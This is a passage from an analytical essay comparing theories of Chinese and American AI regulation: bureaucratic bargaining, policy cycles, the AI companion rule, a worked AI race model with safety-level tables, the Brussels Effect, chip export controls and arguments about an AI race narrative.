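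Another difficulty is that officials tend not to pass bad news upwards. If a company's compliance department, the local CAC office and the national CAC each passed on 80% of the chatbot faults reported to them, the leadership would hear of only about half the faults that engineers reported. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace found evidence of such filtering in China by comparing the economic growth that provinces reported with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. Reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by more in years when provincial leaders changed, when officials have most reason to look successful.

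Filing could suffer from the same problem, because the company runs the tests and wants to pass. Western developers also test themselves, and their managers also like good news. But outsiders in the West have more ways than those in China to learn what an organisation has hidden, through journalists, courts and whistleblowers. The CAC does now take complaints from the public about services that never filed.

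A state may also use its capacity for the wrong purpose. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their movements. The customers weren't infected, but many wanted to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. The health code system worked as designed, and a less capable state couldn't have done this. The authorities later punished the officials responsible.

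Sheehan observes that disclosure rules, model audits and technical standards for AI can serve either censorship or democratic oversight. An official might use a registry of training data to find instructions for making nerve gas, or to find banned accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. In the United States, the government could use export controls to keep a dangerous model from foreign spies, or to punish a company that the president dislikes. If companies come to expect such treatment, they will share less of the information the government needs.

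### Private bodies as a substitute

Ball proposes that private organisations supply the missing expertise. The government would license several of them to certify frontier developers and would oversee their work. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, anyone harmed by a user's misuse of its models, such as a fraud victim, could sue the user but not the developer.

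Ball thinks private certifiers would adopt new technology faster than a government agency, raise money from philanthropists when Congress would not pay, and win companies' trust more easily. Developers could share safety findings through certifiers without giving a regulator evidence it might use in a prosecution. Companies already share some information like this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ball also expects competition between certifiers to show which methods work.

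Competition could equally make certifiers lenient, because a developer can choose whichever is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities, and the banks that sold them paid for the ratings. Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government noticing it.

American aviation shows how hard that can be. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. Ball's certifiers would be independent of the developers, which should help. The government would need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need some who could recheck a certifier's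 work.

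## The view that Chinese regulation follows bureaucratic bargaining and political cycles

In April 2023 the CAC published its draft rule on generative AI, and in July a much milder final version. Tradition and state capacity can't easily explain so quick a change. Many specialists on Chinese politics would instead ask who argued with whom between the two versions and what the leadership was worried about that spring.

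### Bargaining and experiments

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy decisions, including the Three Gorges Dam, in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Hubei province wanted the dam for flood protection, Sichuan stood to lose farmland, and the transport ministry worried about shipping. Because provinces and ministries have the same rank, they had to bargain until they reached a compromise or the top leaders imposed one, and construction did not begin until 1994. Political scientists call this theory fragmented authoritarianism, because citizens can't vote the leaders out but no single body is in charge below the very top.

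Andrew Mertha updated the theory in 2009 after studying later dams. He found that journalists, environmental groups and discontented officials had joined the bargaining. Their campaign against dams on the Nu River helped persuade Premier Wen Jiabao to suspend the project in 2004. Xi Jinping has since set up party commissions, partly to end deadlocks between ministries, and the CAC serves one of these commissions. One might therefore expect less bargaining over AI than over dams.

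Sebastian Heilmann, a German political scientist, describes another way that Chinese leaders settle arguments. They set a broad goal, let some localities try out ways of reaching it, and extend the methods they like to the whole country. Shenzhen tested market reforms in this way from 1980. Heilmann calls this "experimentation under hierarchy", because local officials can experiment but only central leaders can turn a result into national policy.

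Some AI policy in China begins with local trials. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local regulations to promote AI in 2022, and the industry ministry is piloting ethics reviews in ten places. In November 2026 the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said China would systematically sum up its experience of AI governance as it wrote a national law, according to Caixin. But most of the CAC's rules applied to the whole country from the first day, and the CAC has experimented mainly by revising them over time. Sheehan recounts in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the CAC first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021 but hardly enforced the requirement. It took until 2025 to settle the details. Local trials also suit frontier models poorly, because a chatbot released in one city is available in others the same day.

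### How a problem becomes a rule

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan (2024) tries to find out where China's AI rules come from by taking a term or clause from the finished text and looking for its earlier appearances in state media, academic articles and company publications. He describes a four-layer "policy funnel" in which a problem arises in society, leaders and officials interpret it through party ideology, experts and companies debate what to do, and ministries write the rule.

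The clause on delivery riders in the 2022 algorithm rule is a good example. Sociologists had studied how apps set riders' schedules. In 2020 a magazine article based partly on their work described riders risking their safety to meet deadlines and caused a public outcry. Within a year the CAC had added protections for such workers to a draft that began as an attempt to control news feeds. Sheehan finds no sign that Xi helped write any of this. Xi sets the general direction, and officials can turn to him as a last resort.

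Sheehan's method is good at showing who first proposed a clause, but less good at explaining why officials adopt one proposal and ignore another. He says the funnel's layers are porous and rules often "pinball" between them. This is realistic, but it means the funnel could fit almost any history.

### Why regulators do too little and then too much

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire*, a book on Chinese technology regulation, seeks to explain both how officials write rules and how strictly they enforce them. In the interview *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix 2024), she describes a "dynamic pyramid" with the leaders at the top, then the regulators, the companies and the public. She calls its three features hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

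Hierarchy means that regulators answer to the leaders above them, so they watch for signs of what the leaders want. While the leaders favour an industry, punishing its companies is risky, so regulators hold back and complaints pile up. Once the leaders turn against the industry, regulators fear looking soft. Every agency then tries to prove its loyalty and expand its authority, and neither courts nor companies resist much. This produces volatility, as regulation swings from too little to too much. Political scientists call the strict phase campaign-style enforcement, meaning a short, intense drive against a named problem.

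Fragility refers to the damage that abrupt regulation causes. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before it was due. On Christmas Eve the competition regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, Ant's sister company. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% on the next trading day, which wiped out over $100 billion. The shares rose when the regulator later imposed a record $2.8 billion fine, because investors had feared worse. Bad news reaches the leaders slowly, so they see the harm late and may then reverse course just as abruptly.

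Zhang thinks financial regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant, and she rejects the idea that the party simply wanted to attack private business. Her theory explains why the crackdown on Ant went too far, rather than why regulators were concerned in the first place. She told The Wire China in 2024 that AI was at the very beginning of the same cycle, and predicted that regulators would avoid aggressive action against large AI companies. She also told Hendrix that regulation would stay lax until "something really bad happened".

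### Four periods of AI policy

Zhang's model does little to explain when the leaders will change their minds. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that leaders tighten control when they think China is strong in technology and the economy is growing, and loosen it to let companies catch up when they think China is behind and the economy is weak.

| Period | Indicators | Leading agency | Policy |
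|---|---|---|---|
| **"Go-Go"**, 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year; 48% of world investment in AI start-ups in 2017 | Science ministry | National AI plan, subsidies, little regulation |
| **"Crackdown"**, 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021; lead in facial recognition | CAC | Rules on algorithms and deep synthesis; action against Alibaba and others |
| **"Catch-Up"**, late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | CAC and NDRC | Softer generative AI rule; AI law delayed |
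| **"Crossroads"**, from early 2025 | DeepSeek's success; venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50% in a year | Unclear | Labelling rule; "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |

The cycle explains the timing of the 2023 rule well. In late 2022, ChatGPT embarrassed Chinese developers, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and people in China protested against Covid lockdowns. These events gave the leadership reasons to regulate its AI companies lightly.

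The cycle fits other periods less well. Singer and Sheehan write that in 2025 technological confidence and growth moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. But in their "Go-Go" period, the economy was growing steadily while leaders thought China was behind in AI, and policy was permissive. Confidence may therefore matter more than growth. According to Zhang, the government clearly signalled in early 2022 that it was easing its campaign against technology companies. This was months before ChatGPT, so the economy probably started that turn. The algorithm rule of the "Crackdown" also grew out of complaints about news apps that began in 2017, when policy was supposedly at its most relaxed. The cycle may affect when officials finish a rule more than whether they start one.

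### Three months in 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI by itself. The draft required developers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Nobody could guarantee this, since developers train chatbots on billions of web pages, many of which contain errors. The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content.

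Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for amending particular clauses. Baidu, which had released a test version of its chatbot Ernie a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The law professor Zhang Linghan summed up the scholars' case in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The wording was shrewd because it let officials relax the rule in the name of security.

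The final July text asked developers only to take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their data and make it more truthful. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* notes a new section on supporting innovation. The final text also exempted research and in-house use, according to the International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the interim administrative provisions on generative AI services*. The bargaining continued over the technical standard that followed. An early version of the standard required a blacklist of data sources, which later versions dropped, according to *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

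Angela Zhang argues that a "pro-growth faction" of the NDRC and the industry and science ministries beat the CAC. Singer and Sheehan note that the NDRC, which had not signed the earlier rules on algorithms or deep synthesis, signed the final rule second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. They say the order of signatures is one measure of a ministry's influence and affects budgets and careers.

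The order of the signatories is weaker evidence of the NDRC's influence than it looks, because after the CAC they follow the State Council's standard list of ministries, where the NDRC comes before all the others that signed. The fact that the NDRC signed at all is stronger evidence, but it did not sign the 2025 labelling rule, so its influence has varied from one rule to the next.

The speed of the change also suggests that the ministries did not settle it alone. Ministries and provinces argued over the Three Gorges Dam for decades, whereas the generative AI rule changed within three months. Sheehan has since heard that the top leaders decided not to leave AI policy mainly to a content regulator and made the NDRC the coordinator, probably in the second half of 2023. He says the CAC "quickly got the memo" and became more helpful to companies, but warns that some of this is hearsay. If he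 is right, the scholars and companies supplied the amendments, but the amendments succeeded because the leaders had already become more worried about falling behind.

### The argument over AI companions

The CAC's draft rule on AI companions started a similar argument in December 2025. Companies objected most to a clause that would have required each user's separate consent before their conversations could be used for training. Chinese chatbots normally use conversations this way unless users opt out, and the existing standard requires that users be able to find the setting within four clicks. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities company whose commentary Ding translated, asked how many people would agree if the consent request popped up as soon as they opened the app. Geopolitechs wrote that conversation data would become almost impossible to obtain.

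Companies publicly objected less to protecting children, and some objections to the safety clauses came from people with no commercial stake. The draft required a human employee to take over when a user talked about suicide. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, for example, pointed out that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make things worse.

The table compares the draft with the final rule, using the texts and summaries in Geopolitechs, Latham & Watkins, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI.

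| Issue | Draft, December 2025 | Final rule, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI with emotional interaction | Only continuous emotional interaction, with exemptions for tools such as work assistants |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Talk of suicide | A human must take over | The provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
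| Training data and ideology | Must fit "socialist core values" | Must still comply with them |
| Children | Guardian's consent for emotional companions | Consent for under-14s; no virtual partners or relatives for any minor |

Outsiders predicted much of this. In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the consent clause was one of those most likely to be softened, and they doubted that the CAC would apply such strict rules to every chatbot. Ding predicted that the clause on socialist values would be weakened because officials would struggle to enforce it, but the duty remained.

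Companies seem to have won where a clause threatened their products and the party had little at stake. They did not win on ideology, and the final rule became stricter on virtual partners for children. Chinese companies can resist the state on some matters. In Ding's other example, Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. The CAC may also have deliberately asked for too much, and people who had watched the 2023 rule would have predicted the same concessions whether or not it did.

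### Strong models and a weak economy

The period since early 2025 should be the best test of the cycle, because the two causes now point in opposite directions. At a press conference in July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman said that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads, according to TMTPost. AI-related industries were growing by over 30%, but another NDRC official conceded that the wider economy still faced difficulties, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The economy grew by 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, largely because of exports, which is faster than in 2022 but modest by Chinese standards. Sheehan describes young people struggling to find work and employers cutting pay.

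Chinese authorities have introduced many new controls. In 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of its staff gave up their passports. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, agencies issued the companion and ethics rules, standards for humanoid robots, and a draft rule on digital humans, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026). On 28 April the CAC publicly criticised three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Trivium China (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also found that enforcement had intensified. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the rapid creation of a system to control AI risks, China Daily's *Minister calls for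 AI risk control system* (2026) reported.

Yet the CAC softened the companion rule, has accepted chatbots faster than before, and has not launched another campaign like the one against Alibaba. The AI law is still unfinished. In April, two articles in state media argued against passing one soon, saying that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. That month, law scholars at Nanjing University proposed a compromise, a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later rules.

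| Model | Prediction | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sheehan's policy funnel** (2024) | The science ministry, State Council or legislature might take a leading role | The NDRC gained most, and the CAC still led on most rules |
| **Zhang's dynamic pyramid** (2024) | Lax regulation until something goes badly wrong; no aggressive action against large AI companies | No crackdown, but new rules and more enforcement without a domestic disaster |
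| **Singer and Sheehan's cycle** (2025) | Confidence favours control and a weak economy favours restraint; no firm forecast of which would win | More rules, with important concessions to companies |

So far, Zhang has been right that regulators would not attack the large AI companies. Her prediction about disasters has been less accurate, since China wrote strict rules on AI companions even though, as Singer and Sheehan note, it had not had a well-publicised suicide linked to a chatbot. Chinese experts often cited the suicide of a Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI. A defender could say that disasters abroad also count, but regulators could nearly always find one of those to cite.

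Concern about jobs is harder to reconcile with the cycle. In early 2024, Sheehan asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks of AI, and they put its effect on employment sixth. In a similar exercise in early 2026, it came second, almost level with misinformation. The samples are tiny, as he says, but official documents changed in the same direction. The AI+ plan calls for assessments of the risk to employment, and a Beijing arbitrator has ruled that a company broke labour law by dismissing someone because AI could do the job. Here, economic weakness is producing demands for more control over how companies use AI, although under the cycle it should lead to less control.

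The same worry complicates the account of factions. Sheehan has heard that the NDRC, supposedly pro-industry, is increasingly anxious about unemployment, while the CAC has become more accommodating. Bargaining theories often assume that a ministry's position follows from its job. But the NDRC's job includes both growth and employment, so we can't predict whether a rule will be lenient just from knowing that the NDRC won the argument.

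### Can a cycle with so few turns be refuted?

The pattern in Singer and Sheehan's cycle is weak evidence by itself, because the cycle has only three complete periods, which were permissive, strict and permissive. A cause that varied at random between favoring permissive and strict regulation would have a one-in-eight chance of matching all three. Suppose a researcher could choose among five such causes, for example growth, confidence in technology, American pressure, the party's calendar and changes of personnel. If they varied independently, the chance that at least one matched all three periods would be 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. Real causes do not vary at random, however, and Singer and Sheehan also have evidence from documents and interviews.

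The cycle theory is also easy to defend against contrary evidence, because nobody can measure the leaders' confidence directly. Researchers who infer it from policy would treat a strict new rule as a sign of confidence, then use that confidence to explain the rule. They could avoid this by measuring confidence first. Sheehan already uses the frequency of a term in state newspapers as a rough guide to the party's interest in it. Researchers could similarly count claims that China has caught up with the United States, publish a forecast, and check it against the next batch of rules.

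Zhang's model draws on more cases, because she finds the same swings in property and pandemic policy. Its weakness is that "until something really bad happens" specifies no date or threshold, so a long quiet period could never prove the model wrong.

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 covered the party's centenary and the months before its 2022 congress. It also destroyed much of the private tutoring industry, which had little to do with confidence in AI. The party's calendar might therefore explain the crackdown equally well as technological confidence. The next year may help show which explanation is better, because the next congress is due in autumn 2027. If the calendar matters most, control should tighten before then even if the economy stays weak, whereas if Singer and Sheehan are right, a sharp tightening is much more likely after an economic recovery.

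## The view that competition between states sets the limits of regulation

China relaxed its generative AI rule in 2023 partly because its leaders feared falling behind the United States. Scholars of international rivalry think the same fear limits regulation in every country that hopes to lead in AI. In their view, competition with other states limits how strict a government's rules can be, while its traditions, staff and internal quarrels affect which rules it writes within that limit.

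The mechanism is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what seems sensible for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose that testing a new model properly takes three months. If the United States and China both require the tests, both lose three months and neither gains on the other. If only the United States requires them, American developers lose nearly half of a seven-month lead. Each government might prefer that both be strict, yet choose light rules because it fears being strict alone. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an extreme version, a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

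The remedy depends on what each government would do if it knew the other was regulating strictly. If each would regulate strictly too, they only need to reassure each other. If each would use the chance to overtake the other, they need a way to enforce a deal. A simple model shows when each case holds.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Solving the case of two teams that know each other's capabilities requires only school algebra.

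Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, which hurts everyone, at 0. It values its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

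Let the leader's capability exceed the laggard's by *d*. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so *d* = 0.2 means that the laggard could draw level with a completely safe leader by giving up a fifth of its own safety. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

- **Accept defeat.** The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, so accepting is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
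- **Undercut the leader.** To win, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Its AI works with that probability, so undercutting is worth just under *s* − *d*.

The laggard undercuts if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The highest safety the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins at that level.

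With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit on the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with one just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while accepting defeat would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
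|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Racing leaves both teams worse off. In the top row, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. But the laggard could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8, so a promise to choose complete safety wouldn't be enough. At an enmity of 0.2, the laggard has no reason to do this, because accepting defeat is also worth 0.8.

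In the model, the state that is behind is the one tempted to cut corners on safety. The leader does so only because it expects its rival to, and the further ahead it is, the more safety measures it can take without losing its lead. A lead therefore makes regulation less risky in the model, contrary to American politicians who say that their country can't risk regulating AI because it is ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Under the model, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows how capable anyone is, one in three if each knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if each knows both. If that is right, CAISI's published comparisons of American and Chinese AI models may do some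 harm.

The model assumes a single prize, a one-for-one trade between safety and speed, and a race that the team with the higher score always wins. It also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter and that each team chooses its level of safety once. Governments, unlike the model's teams, affect safety through rules, so the model applies to them only if those rules slow developers down. Converting a seven-month lead into a value of *d* would require knowing how many months the precautions would take. The model is therefore useful for working out what makes a race more dangerous, but the 60% figure isn't a forecast.

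### Luck, secrecy and waiting

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and several co-authors have developed models that relax these assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) allows for luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. Its chance of winning rises with a parameter called decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 50. As decisiveness increases without limit, the leader's safety approaches *d*/*e*, as in the older model.

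States take more care when the outcome of a race depends more on luck, because cutting corners then gains them little. The history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Secrecy and haste came after the estimates narrowed. Frontier AI may follow the same course if developers become more confident that more computing power will produce better models.

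Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy also depends on luck. In Emery-Xu and his co-authors' main example, it is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge helps, because a state that can see it is far behind stops racing. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

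Another change to the assumptions, more worrying for AI, is that the loser's precautions matter too, because both sides run risky tests along the way. Both sides then take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Frontier AI is probably closer to this case than to a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. For example, the models that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 were still in testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that a democracy takes more risks when it races an autocracy, but this follows from their assumption that autocracies care less about disasters.

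In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A hostile and fairly capable laggard may then gamble on an unsafe version because that is its only chance of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up. The formula *d*/*e* instead implies that a close race is the most dangerous. The models therefore differ on whether a longer American lead would make the world safer. Enmity never reduces the risk in any of them and often increases it.

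### When competition makes rules stricter

Other political scientists think competition can raise standards. David Vogel made this argument in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they couldn't give up such a large market. German carmakers, which were already building cleaner cars for California, then supported stricter limits in Europe, where their French and Italian competitors would find them harder to meet.

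Trading up requires a large, rich market with strict rules, and exporters that can't afford to leave it. It also helps if some companies gain when their competitors have to meet the same standard. Frontier AI has a few such companies, because developers that already test carefully lose least when everyone has to test. Anthropic, for example, supported California's S.B. 53 and has called for mandatory testing.

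But trade can raise standards only between places that trade, and the United States and China sell each other very little frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Chinese developers reach many Western users through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has little leverage over a developer that earns nothing from the download. Trading up could therefore raise standards across the West without affecting the most important rivalry, the one between the United States and China.

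Bradford's Brussels Effect is a more specific version of the idea, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide without any treaty. Bradford gives five conditions for this effect, which frontier AI only partly meets.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A market too large to give up | Partly. The EU has about 450 million people, but developers have many customers elsewhere |
| A regulator able to enforce the rules | Partly. The fines are large, but the AI Office has only about 40 safety specialists |
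| Strict rules | Mostly, though the Act may not cover models still in the laboratory |
| A target that can't move away from the rules | Partly. European users stay where they are, but developers can decline to serve them |
| A product that is cheaper to make to one standard | Yes for training, less so for release |

The last condition matters most. A developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost, so a European rule that changes the training changes the model for everyone. Safety tests and technical documents also apply to the model as a whole. But a developer can easily vary where it releases the model. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images. So we should expect European rules on testing and documentation to spread, while European limits on release may only leave Europeans with fewer models.

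### Chips as a weapon

In both the race model and the Brussels Effect, governments are competitors that adjust their own rules. A government may also be able to slow its rival down. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. They argued that global trade and finance run through networks with a few central hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used records from SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service for banks, to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

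The supply chain for advanced AI chips has similar hubs. Nvidia designs most of the chips in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because all three rely on American technology, the US government claims authority even over some sales between foreign companies, though it has used this authority unevenly.

| Date | American policy on chips for China |
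|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| November 2023 | Requires licences for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends limits to most of the world |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration decides not to enforce that rule's new requirements |
| January 2026 | Considers some sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
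| May 2026 | Confirms that the 2023 licence requirement still applies |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres |

*Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, covers the 2023 licence requirement and the later guidance. Under the January 2026 change, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that enough chips remained for American buyers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and guard against remote use by the wrong customers.

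The November rule closes a large gap. Chinese developers that couldn't buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The rule cuts off Chinese companies and gives data centres a reason to find out who their customers are, so it has something of both effects that Farrell and Newman describe.

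The US government doesn't act as a single player on export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, announced in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. Officials also disagree about what winning would mean. Supporters of the controls want to keep the best chips away from China. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. A theory of bargaining among ministries would fit this part of American policy rather well.

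In the race model, export controls can increase the leader's safety by widening its lead, but they can also undo that gain by increasing enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety can rise from 0.4 to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 0.75, safety returns to 0.4. Weaponized interdependence also invites retaliation. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need, and suspended the controls after a truce with Trump.

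The controls are some of the strictest rules on AI anywhere, and they exist because of rivalry. They therefore also count against the simple claim that rivalry prevents regulation. The Trump administration used the same kind of legal power when it wanted to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026. Rivalry may make it harder for a government to regulate its own developers for the public's safety while making it easier to regulate them for national security.

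### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that governments act on fear of their rivals but argues that this fear leads them to the wrong policy. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security, but questions whether the sacrifice makes a country more secure. It can do so only if the added speed produces a lasting lead, regulation really slows developers down, and a faster, less regulated country is safer overall.

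Abiri rejects all three assumptions, noting first that the lead of American models over Chinese ones shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On speed, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, citing Tesla and BYD, car companies that grew out of environmental standards. On security, Abiri expects deregulation to help hackers and propagandists soon and makers of biological weapons later, and eventually to leave governments with AI they can't control. Each country faces these dangers whoever builds the models, so Abiri concludes that racing to build them makes everyone less safe.

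The argument about the lead is weaker than it looks, because American companies have kept an average lead of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers have usually matched a given American model within months, but by then American companies have released better ones. If a seven-month lead at the right moment were decisive, a government might reasonably give up a lot to keep it. Some scholars also dispute that racing makes countries less secure. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

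Abiri's title also describes a different problem from the one in the race model. If good rules delay developers very little, a government could adopt them alone and benefit, whatever its rivals did. Governments that refused would be making a mistake, and better evidence could change their minds. In a collective-action problem, evidence isn't enough, because each government already understands its situation and still does better by skimping on safety. Which description fits probably depends on how much the rule delays developers. Publishing a safety framework takes a company very little time, while a rule to hold back finished models could delay each release by six months.

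### Who promotes the idea of a race

A more radical objection is that companies and security officials have exaggerated the race because it serves their interests. In 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, traced the race argument through debates about privacy and competition law. In his notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials made a similar case against a set of competition bills, and reporters found that all twelve had ties to groups linked to or funded by technology companies.

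Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's S.B. 1047 would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its arguments for looser copyright rules.

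Security officials also encouraged talk of an AI cold war. In 2021, a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes such talk largely to "securitisation", the process by which officials and commentators come to treat an ordinary policy matter as a threat to national security, which can make caution look disloyal. In 2026, for example, allies of the industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to a panel on the dangers of AI, as Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

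The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that companies use the idea of competition between states to block rules and now also to win subsidies, contracts and other government support. The idea doesn't help all of them equally, since Nvidia lost a large market because of the export controls that follow from it.

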